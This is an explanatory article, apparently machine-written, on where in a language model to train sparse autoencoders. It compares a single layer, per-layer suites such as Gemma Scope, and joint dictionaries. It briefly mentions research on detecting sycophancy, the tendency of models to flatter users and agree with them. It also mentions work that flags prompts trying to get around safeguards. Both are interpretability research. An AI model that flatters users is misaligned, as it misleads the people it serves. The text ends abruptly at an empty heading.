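# Sparse autoencoders at one layer, at every layer, or shared across all layers

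## Background: layers, the residual stream and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few items from a large learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because the numbers in the raw state mean little individually, while many of the learned items do mean something on their own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports an item in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others that respond to errors in code. A language model's state changes at each of its many layers, so anyone who builds an SAE must decide which layer to train it on, or how to handle several at once.

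### One running sum per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a starting vector for each, the embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on each token separately. Both parts compute an output and add it to the token's vector. The vector that collects these additions is the residual stream. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $o_\ell$ is the combined output of layer $\ell$'s attention and MLP, the residual stream after layer $L$ is

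$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} o_\ell .$$

The vector $h_L$ is the token's activation at layer $L$.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out several consequences of this additive form in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A vector that layer 3 adds stays in the sum through every later layer unless one of them adds its negative. They saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, as they would if the neurons erased whatever they detected. The sum also doesn't show which layer added what. After layer 20, the stream holds the combined contributions of layers 1 to 20 and nothing from later layers.

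The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already added their outputs to the same vector. The individual coordinates of this vector have no special status, because rotating the whole space and rotating the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Anyone looking for meaning in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions rather than coordinates.

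Adjacent layers hold similar vectors. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) compared each layer's activations with the next layer's over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's mean. They found that the similarity is greater in larger models, and confirmed that the vectors' norms grow with depth.

### Features that share dimensions

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than $d$ features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

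An example from the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), with three features in two dimensions, shows how superposition works and how it fails. Three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart in a plane, stand for French, legal and cooking text. We read off a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero (the ReLU function). For a text that is only French, with strength 2, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, which correctly become 2, 0 and 0. For a text that is French and legal, each with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout finds the right two features at half their strength. If all three features are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for a text with none of them.

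Superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real models have far more room, because the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

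A model can spread one feature's computation over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. For example, if a model represents French by adding 2 units of the French direction to the residual stream, nothing in training requires one layer to supply both units. Layer 5 might add 1.2 and layer 6 the remaining 0.8, so that neither layer's output contains the whole feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that this is natural for a transformer because each layer only adds to a sum. Two neighbouring layers therefore behave almost like parallel branches, and a model with more layers than a computation has steps can split one step between them. The residual stream after layer 6 does hold both units, but an SAE at layer 5 receives only 1.2. Templeton and colleagues regard features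 that later layers complete as a fundamental problem.

A different problem, duplication, arises when a feature is complete at, say, layer 5 and remains in the sum afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are present over five successive layers and a third, computed from those two, is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries at each layer would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, along with many causal links that only show features persisting from one layer to the next. An ideal description across layers would need three latents.

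### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The features of a trained model are unknown, so both their directions and their strengths must be recovered from activations alone. There are more unknown strengths than measured numbers, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Monosemanticity*, but sparsity makes recovery feasible. Exact methods for such problems take a great deal of computation. Bricken and colleagues also avoided strong methods because a powerful solver might find structure in the activations that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE is deliberately simple, about as powerful as one MLP.

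It has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with $d$ numbers, into $n$ latent activations $z$, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from them. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the original version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

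and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The latents and their directions together form the dictionary. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. The left-hand term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

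The L1 penalty lowers the strength even of latents that should be active, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent with a decoder direction of length one and a true strength of 2, minimising $(2 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = 2 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the latent's strength is 1.8. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every $z$ tiny and every decoder direction long. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

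The TopK version drops the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

with the same decoder as before. Whoever trains it chooses the number of active latents directly and has no $\lambda$ to tune. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructs activations better than the ReLU version at the same sparsity, with a gap that widens as dictionaries grow. The price is rigidity, because a plain token and a complicated one both get exactly $k$ latents. Two later rules relax this. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch of examples, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

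A latent does not necessarily correspond to a feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, made some directions far more common than others, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on them. The dictionaries explained 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions closely matched a latent, and nearly all of those were among the most common. The best of the other designs in the same setting recovered 43% of the directions.

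### Five measures of a dictionary

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Number of latents in the dictionary | 33,554,432 in the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues |
| L0 | Average number of latents active per activation vector | Under 300 in that same SAE, or fewer than one latent in 100,000 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | Squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations; lower is better | 0.097 for a dictionary that Lawson and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m, a small open model: the reconstruction misses about a tenth of the variance |
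| Cross-entropy increase | Rise in the model's next-token prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation | 0.565 for that same dictionary: the probability of the correct token falls, on geometric average, to about 57% of its old value |
| Dead latents | Latents that never activate on a large sample, commonly ten million tokens | About 65% of the 34-million-latent SAE of Templeton and colleagues |

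Width and L0 are meaningful only when considered together with the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate entry for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure. A fair comparison between two dictionaries holds width and L0 fixed, or at least reports them.

Activation vectors get longer with depth, so if a dictionary were trained on several layers with plain squared error, the layers with the largest vectors would dominate training. Lawson and colleagues chose FVU, which divides the squared error by the variance, to avoid this. FVU can still make a dictionary look better than it is. In some models a few activation values are enormously larger than the rest, and Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these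 can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructed this direction perfectly but missed a third of the remaining variance would still explain 99.97% of the total. They report a real case in which a dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

The increase in cross-entropy shows whether the lost part of the activation mattered to the model, which FVU cannot. A direction can have high variance and still matter little. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Some researchers compare the increase with the one caused by replacing the activation with zeros,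 but zeros raise cross-entropy so much that almost any dictionary looks good. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 avoided 98.2% of the increase caused by zeros, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Dead latents waste dictionary width. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% at 16 million latents by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a small loss term that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. The problem is mostly under control at modest widths. In the runs of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint, where a latent counts as dead if it goes unused for ten million activations.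 This criterion is easier to meet in a dictionary trained on many layers, since a latent counts as alive if any layer's vector activates it.

### Where in the model to train

These definitions apply to activations from any layer, so the choice of layer remains open. One option is to train an SAE on a single layer, usually as wide as the budget allows; Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries on the middle layer. Another is a per-layer suite, with a separate SAE for each layer. The third is to train one dictionary on all layers jointly, as either a multi-layer SAE or a crosscoder. A multi-layer SAE treats each layer's vector as a separate training example and uses the same weights for all of them. A crosscoder takes in the vectors from several layers together, with separate weights for each layer, and reconstructs them all from one shared set of latent activations.

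The strategies can be compared by what part of the model they cover, how much compute they need, and whether they can show a feature persisting from layer to layer. Coverage depends partly on the sum $h_L$, which gives a dictionary at layer $L$ access to whatever earlier layers left in the stream but not to what later layers add. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with their methods would take much more compute than training the model had. An SAE at one layer cannot show persistence because it has no latents from other layers to compare with its own. Separately trained SAEs number their latents independently, so latent 512 at layer 10 has no special relation to latent 512 at layer 11. A joint dictionary gives a latent one identity at every layer, but whether that latent stands for the same concept at each layer remains to be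 tested.

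## One large dictionary at a single layer

The simplest strategy is to use the whole training budget at one point in the model. Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, published in May 2024, is the clearest example. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, which differed mainly in width, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They explain why they chose that location, measure how increasing the width affects the results, and discuss what they think this approach misses.

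### Why the middle of the residual stream

They give three reasons, only one of which is about the middle layer. The simplest is compute. An SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pair of latent and input dimension, so a dictionary of a given size needs fewer weights when its input is shorter. In a model with 4,096 residual dimensions and 16,384 neurons per MLP, a dictionary of 65,536 latents needs about 540 million weights for the residual stream and about 2.1 billion for an MLP layer. This difference is the same at every layer.

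They also hoped to partly avoid cross-layer superposition, since the residual stream adds together the parts of a feature that different earlier layers wrote. If anything, this favors a later layer, where the residual stream sums the outputs of more layers.

They picked the middle layer because they expected abstract features there, and the latents they found fit that expectation. One latent responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and also to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When they forced this latent to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

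Some latents also correspond to intermediate steps in reasoning. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They then switched off active latents one at a time to measure each one's effect on predicting "sad" over "happy". The two with the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, so the middle of the model contains both the evidence and a tentative conclusion drawn from it.

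All three dictionaries come from the same layer, though, so these results show that the middle of the model contains abstract features, but not that it contains more of them than a later layer does.

### What extra width buys

| Latents | Dead at the end of training | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

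In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 12 times as many live ones.

A latent counts as dead here if it does not activate over ten million tokens, but a useful latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would usually meet that criterion. Some of the 22 million dead latents may therefore be rarely active rather than useless. Most probably died because training failed, since the countermeasures of Gao and colleagues prevent nearly all such deaths in a dictionary half as wide.

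Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues varied both and found that, when compute is split optimally between them, the loss falls roughly as a power law of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about the same factor. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used this analysis to decide how long to train the 34-million-latent dictionary.

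Gao and colleagues published a full formula for GPT-4, which they fitted to dictionaries trained until the error stopped improving. For $n$ latents of which $k$ are active, the FVU is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50\,+\,0.26 \ln k\,-\,0.017 \ln n\,-\,0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{\,-1.32\,-\,0.085 \ln k}.$$

The left exponential shrinks as the dictionary widens, but the right one does not contain $n$, so extra width cannot reduce it. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.36 at one million latents, 0.30 at 16 million and 0.20 for an infinitely wide dictionary. Gao and colleagues also found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as about $n^{0.65}$, so training a dictionary with 16 million latents takes roughly 100 times as much compute as training one with one million. They do not fully understand why some error would remain at infinite width, but suspect that part of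 what the residual stream contains has little structure for a dictionary to learn.

Lower reconstruction error is weak evidence of better latents, since extra width makes reconstruction easier whether or not the latents mean anything. Templeton and colleagues call their loss a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features, so they checked coverage directly.

### Which concepts get a latent

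To test whether a dictionary had a latent for a given concept, "Scaling Monosemanticity" gave the model a short phrase, such as a physicist's name, and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each one responds to, and a person judged whether any description picked out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

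Whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends largely on how often the concept occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods (100 to 200 of each) occur in that text with whether a latent for each exists. A dictionary is more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency exceeds roughly one over the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, that is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens. They infer that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

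By a rough calculation, going from 12 million live latents to a billion at one layer would multiply the compute by about 7,000 if the training data has to grow in proportion to the width, which they suggest is plausible. With the slower growth in tokens that Gao and colleagues measured, the factor is about 1,500, but they expect that trend to break eventually because each latent would have ever fewer examples to learn from. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features even in the middle layer, and have no estimate of the total.

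The missing latents are a somewhat smaller problem than they seem. A dictionary with no latent for New York City may still have one for large non-capital cities and another for New York state, which together identify it.

Conversely, extra latents do not always represent new concepts. The narrowest of the three dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco, while the middle one has two and the widest has eleven, each for something more specific. Other extra latents do represent new concepts, such as a group about earthquakes that the two wider dictionaries have and the narrowest lacks.

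Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer an explanation for some of the splitting. They found that in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curves and surfaces. A dictionary could describe such a curve with a few latents that together span the space containing it, or with many latents that each respond to one stretch. In practice SAEs mix the two, which breaks the concept into fragments that mean little individually. A single-layer dictionary therefore uses some of its width to describe the same concept many times.

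Probing results are mixed on whether wider dictionaries are better. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a known property from activations or latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports results for probes on SAE latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, with widths from 16,000 to a million. Width made almost no difference, with a slight trend in favour of smaller dictionaries. Gao and colleagues, however, found that wider dictionaries generally did better across 61 classification tasks. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues scored the single best latent for each task, whereas the Gemma probes could combine several latents to detect a concept that had no latent of its own.

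### What the sum leaves out

Making an SAE at one layer wider does not let it capture what later layers add. Templeton and colleagues concede that such an SAE cannot be used to properly interpret features that later layers finish computing.

If a later layer only scales a feature up, a dictionary at an earlier layer finds the right meaning at the wrong strength. But a later layer can also change which texts activate the feature. Suppose layer 5 adds 1.2 units of the "French" direction whenever a text is in French or Catalan, and layer 7 adds another 0.8 units if the text is French and subtracts 1.2 if it is Catalan. After layer 7, the feature is 2.0 for French and 0 for Catalan, but a dictionary at layer 6 finds 1.2 for both. A researcher who looks at the texts that activate the layer 6 latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two languages, and a wider dictionary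 at layer 6 wouldn't fix this.

The argument for the residual stream also assumes that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum long enough for the dictionary to read it and for later layers to use it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that much of it does not. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only built on one another, the similarities would be around zero or positive. In five of seven open model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

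If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer removes the earlier contribution entirely in some directions and reinforces it in a smaller set. When they intervened on a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match, so the pattern is not a coincidence of geometry. The pattern is absent from untrained models and develops during pretraining. They describe the process as layers proposing candidate features and later layers rejecting the inappropriate ones.

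A single dictionary at layer $L$ reads that layer's newest output before layer $L+1$ has corrected it, so some of its latents may describe content that is gone one layer later, and the dictionary doesn't show which ones. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why SAE latents often respond to more than their descriptions imply, and why steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding to its activations) requires extreme values. For example, Templeton and colleagues had to set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum before the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

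The corrections are strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. That range includes the middle layer but not a layer at three quarters of the depth, which is a reason to prefer the later one. However, this is an inference from geometry, and only a comparison of dictionaries at both depths could confirm it. It is also not known whether Claude 3 Sonnet shows the same pattern.

### Where others put the dictionary

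OpenAI chose a later point in the model than Anthropic did. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionaries five-sixths of the way through the model. For GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, they used layer 8, which they describe as three quarters of the way through. That is correct if layers are counted from zero. They wanted a layer that had many features but was not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

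A layer three quarters of the way through the model has since become a common default. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) call this standard practice in *ScopeSAE*, citing Gao and colleagues, but they argue against any fixed layer and choose one for each token. Gao and colleagues had modest evidence for the original choice. Their early dictionaries on the last layer of GPT-2 small looked worse than those on layer 8, so they kept layer 8 for everything else. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) justifies similar depths as a compromise between early layers, which represent words and syntax, and final layers, which prepare the output.

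The choice of layer depends as much on which SAEs are available as on theory. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released an SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 65,536 latents, trained on data from a million chatbot conversations. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used it because they knew of no other public SAE for that model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also used it, but recommended choosing the layer by testing on held-out data. Bhalla and colleagues, several of them at Goodfire, also worked on layer 19.

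People who use SAEs for a particular purpose sometimes have a more specific reason for choosing a layer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* uses the layer where ordinary probes on raw activations worked best, which is fair to the probes but may not suit the SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports a method tuned at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, because the second half of the model was expected to be good for steering, and also tests it at layer 17. Benchmarks tend to use a middle layer. For example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, including how well one or five latents can predict the answers to 113 classification tasks. A ranking at one layer doesn't show whether the same design would win at another.

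| Model | Layer | Approximate depth | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | 50% | Templeton and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 75% | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 83% | Gao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 75% | Zeng and colleagues, for their single-layer baselines |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 60% | Bohacek and colleagues; Suresh and colleagues |
| Llama 8B | 25 | 80% | *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* |
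| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 50% | *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 50% | *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31 | 75% | *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17 and 32 | 45% and 80% | *Steering LLMs?* |

Studies of Gemma 2 9B alone use four different layers. Their findings about the model's latents can therefore describe different activations, and two studies could disagree only because of layer depth.

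### What changes with depth

Gao and colleagues compared layers directly by training a dictionary with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, at each layer of GPT-2 small. The answer depended on the measure:

- Reconstruction error rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell.
- Replacing the activations with reconstructions hurt the model's predictions more at every successive layer, including the last two.
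- Latents in early layers were easier to explain as simple token patterns.
- Latents in later layers did better at recovering known features, and switching one off changed the predictions for fewer tokens.
- Early layers needed noticeably more training tokens to converge.

The best layer in that list depends on the goal. Early layers are better for latents with simple explanations, and late layers are better for latents that match known concepts. Reconstruction error is a particularly poor guide to choosing a layer. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token of a text has a vector more than ten times as long as the others. Its relative reconstruction error is easy to keep low, but even small relative errors in it do a lot of damage to predictions. Gao and colleagues found no clear relation across layers between reconstruction error and the harm to predictions. The sweep's results may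 also transfer badly to newer models, because GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no layer-to-layer correction.

Bohacek and colleagues tested whether layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B was a reasonable choice for studying sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They had the model write sycophantic, neutral and dismissive responses, then trained a probe at each of 11 layers, from 5 to 29, to classify the responses from the raw activations. Accuracy ranged from 0.945 to 0.973, against about 0.33 for guessing. Layers 13 and 15 did best. Layer 19, at 0.952, tied with three other layers and beat only layer 25, although Bohacek and colleagues describe it as near the peak.

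These results don't reliably rank the layers, because the gap between the best and the worst is only 0.028, while the standard deviation across the five test splits was between 0.014 and 0.041. The task was also easy. The sycophantic responses were extravagant (one addressed its reader as a supreme being), and every layer scored about 95%, which left little room for differences to show. The sweep suggests that probes can detect a property this obvious at almost any layer. But the probes used raw activations, so the sweep doesn't show that an SAE would have a latent for the property at every layer.

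Suresh and colleagues use SAEs to flag unusual prompts, such as ones full of typing errors or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Their score combines an SAE's reconstruction error with the number and rarity of its active latents. They report that their classification of prompts as normal or unusual was also consistent across layers.

Steering depends more on the choice of layer than detection does, at least near the end of the model. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies the assistant persona in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model with public SAEs of the chosen type at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Preliminary steering at layer 29 had little effect on the text the model wrote, with only five layers left to act on the change, and the study uses the other three layers. A researcher who wants to change the model's behaviour therefore has to steer early enough for later layers to respond, while the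 exact depth matters less for detection, at least of conspicuous properties.

These studies mostly lack the evidence that would settle which layer to choose, which is steering results for the same concepts at many depths with comparable SAEs. Researchers often hedge by training SAEs at several depths. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes nine SAEs at four depths of a 35-billion-parameter model, with 200 million training tokens for each. Lawson and colleagues found that a single-layer SAE works best on activations from its own layer, so an SAE trained at the wrong layer is a poor substitute for one trained at the right layer.

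## A separate dictionary at every layer

A per-layer suite has an SAE for every layer, so researchers don't have to choose a single layer. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of this kind for its open Gemma 2 models, in 2024. It has about 30 million latents spread across more than 400 dictionaries. That is nearly as many latents as Templeton and colleagues put into their widest dictionary, which they trained at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet.

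Each dictionary is therefore much narrower, usually with 16,000 to 131,000 latents. If coverage in Gemma depends on frequency as it does in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 131,000 live latents covers concepts that occur about once in 131,000 tokens. The widest Claude dictionary covers concepts about 90 times rarer, but only at one layer.

### Gemma Scope

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries at three sites per layer: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. They covered every layer of the two smaller models but only three layers of the largest.

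| Model | Layers | All three sites at every layer | Residual stream at selected layers (counted from zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16K and 65K latents | Layer 12: four more widths from 32K to 524K; layers 5, 12 and 19: 1M |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 16K and 131K latents | Layer 20: four more widths from 32K to 524K; layers 9, 20 and 31: 1M |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | None | Layers 10, 22 and 34: 131K |
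| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 42 | None | Layers 9, 20 and 31: 16K and 131K |

Three sites at each of 68 layers, with two widths per site, make 408 dictionaries with about 25 million latents in total. Six dictionaries with a million latents each account for most of the remaining latents. Lieberum and colleagues also trained several versions of each dictionary with different numbers of active latents, for a total of over 2,000 dictionaries.

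The training procedure is nearly the same at every site. They ran the model on text like its pretraining data, saved the activations, and shuffled them in groups of about a million. They then divided the activations at each site by a constant so that the average squared length was one. Without this step, the same settings would behave differently from layer to layer, because the raw lengths vary by several orders of magnitude.

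The dictionaries use the JumpReLU rule, with its learned threshold for each latent, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 ,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. Unlike the L1 penalty, this one causes no shrinkage. The drawback is that a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the count the same, which gives training no gradient to follow, so Lieberum and colleagues used an approximate gradient for the thresholds. Dictionaries with 16,000 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and the others on 8 billion.

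The project took over 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space. Storing 8 billion activation vectors from one site in one layer of the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found storage cheaper than running the model again, typically by a factor of at least ten for data kept 10 to 100 days. Storing the activations also let them retrain dictionaries with different sparsity whenever they wanted. Training a dictionary with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 vectors, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

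To see how quality changes with depth, they plotted the cross-entropy increase against L0 at roughly evenly spaced layers of the 2B and 9B models. They describe the results as consistent and smoothly varying throughout, so no part of either model failed conspicuously, and they don't name a best depth.

The site made a clearer difference. Residual-stream dictionaries left about the same fraction of variance unexplained as attention and MLP dictionaries, but they degraded the model's predictions more. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers get all their information about earlier ones through the residual stream. One MLP's output is only a small part of that stream, so even a large relative error in it is small compared with the whole stream.

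### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2

He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, built a similar suite for Llama 3.1 8B with far less infrastructure. It has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths (about 32,000 and 131,000 latents), or about 21 million latents in total. Three of the positions match Gemma Scope's. The fourth holds transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and so are not strictly autoencoders.

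These dictionaries use TopK with 50 active latents. He et al. started training with 4,096 active latents and reduced this to 50 over the first tenth of the run, which brought latents into use much earlier. After training, they replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 latents on average, with almost no loss in quality.

Instead of saving activations, He and colleagues generated them during training, because a token takes 2 bytes as text but about 8,000 bytes as an activation vector. The language model filled a buffer with activations, the SAE trained on random samples from it, and the model refilled it once half of them had been used. One Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train an SAE this way. The drawback is that training two dictionaries of different widths at the same position means generating the same activations twice.

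He and colleagues ranked the sites differently from the Gemma team. Their residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than their dictionaries at other sites on L0, explained variance and the cross-entropy increase. They calculate explained variance by dividing the error by the activation's squared length rather than by its variance, which raises the score at any site where all activations share a large offset. But that can't explain why the two teams disagree on cross-entropy, and neither team resolves that disagreement.

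They trained the dictionaries on the base model and also tested them on Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama. Of the residual-stream dictionaries, only the two at the last layer got noticeably worse. A suite makes such exceptions easy to find, while a researcher with only one dictionary, at layer 31, might have concluded that SAEs don't transfer at all.

Google DeepMind's successor suite, Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. It keeps the same three sites and adds transcoders at every layer. Every layer has dictionaries with 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers in each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have more widths and sparsity levels, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million latents.

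The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers. Every model has crosscoders trained on the same four layers, and the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs at many layers from one set of latents. Single-layer dictionaries still make up most of the release.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
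| Sites | Attention, MLP, residual stream | The same, plus transcoders | The same, plus transcoders |
| Widths at every layer | 16K, and 65K or 131K | 32K and 131K | 16K and 262K |
| Dictionaries over several layers | None | None | Crosscoders on four layers; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Storage | About 22.5 petabytes | Generates activations during training | About 110 petabytes |
| Total dictionary parameters | Hundreds of billions | Not reported | Over 1 trillion |

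Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the post that announced the newer suite's release in December, reports the suite's storage and parameter totals. The newer suite took about five times as much storage as the first.

### What full coverage allows

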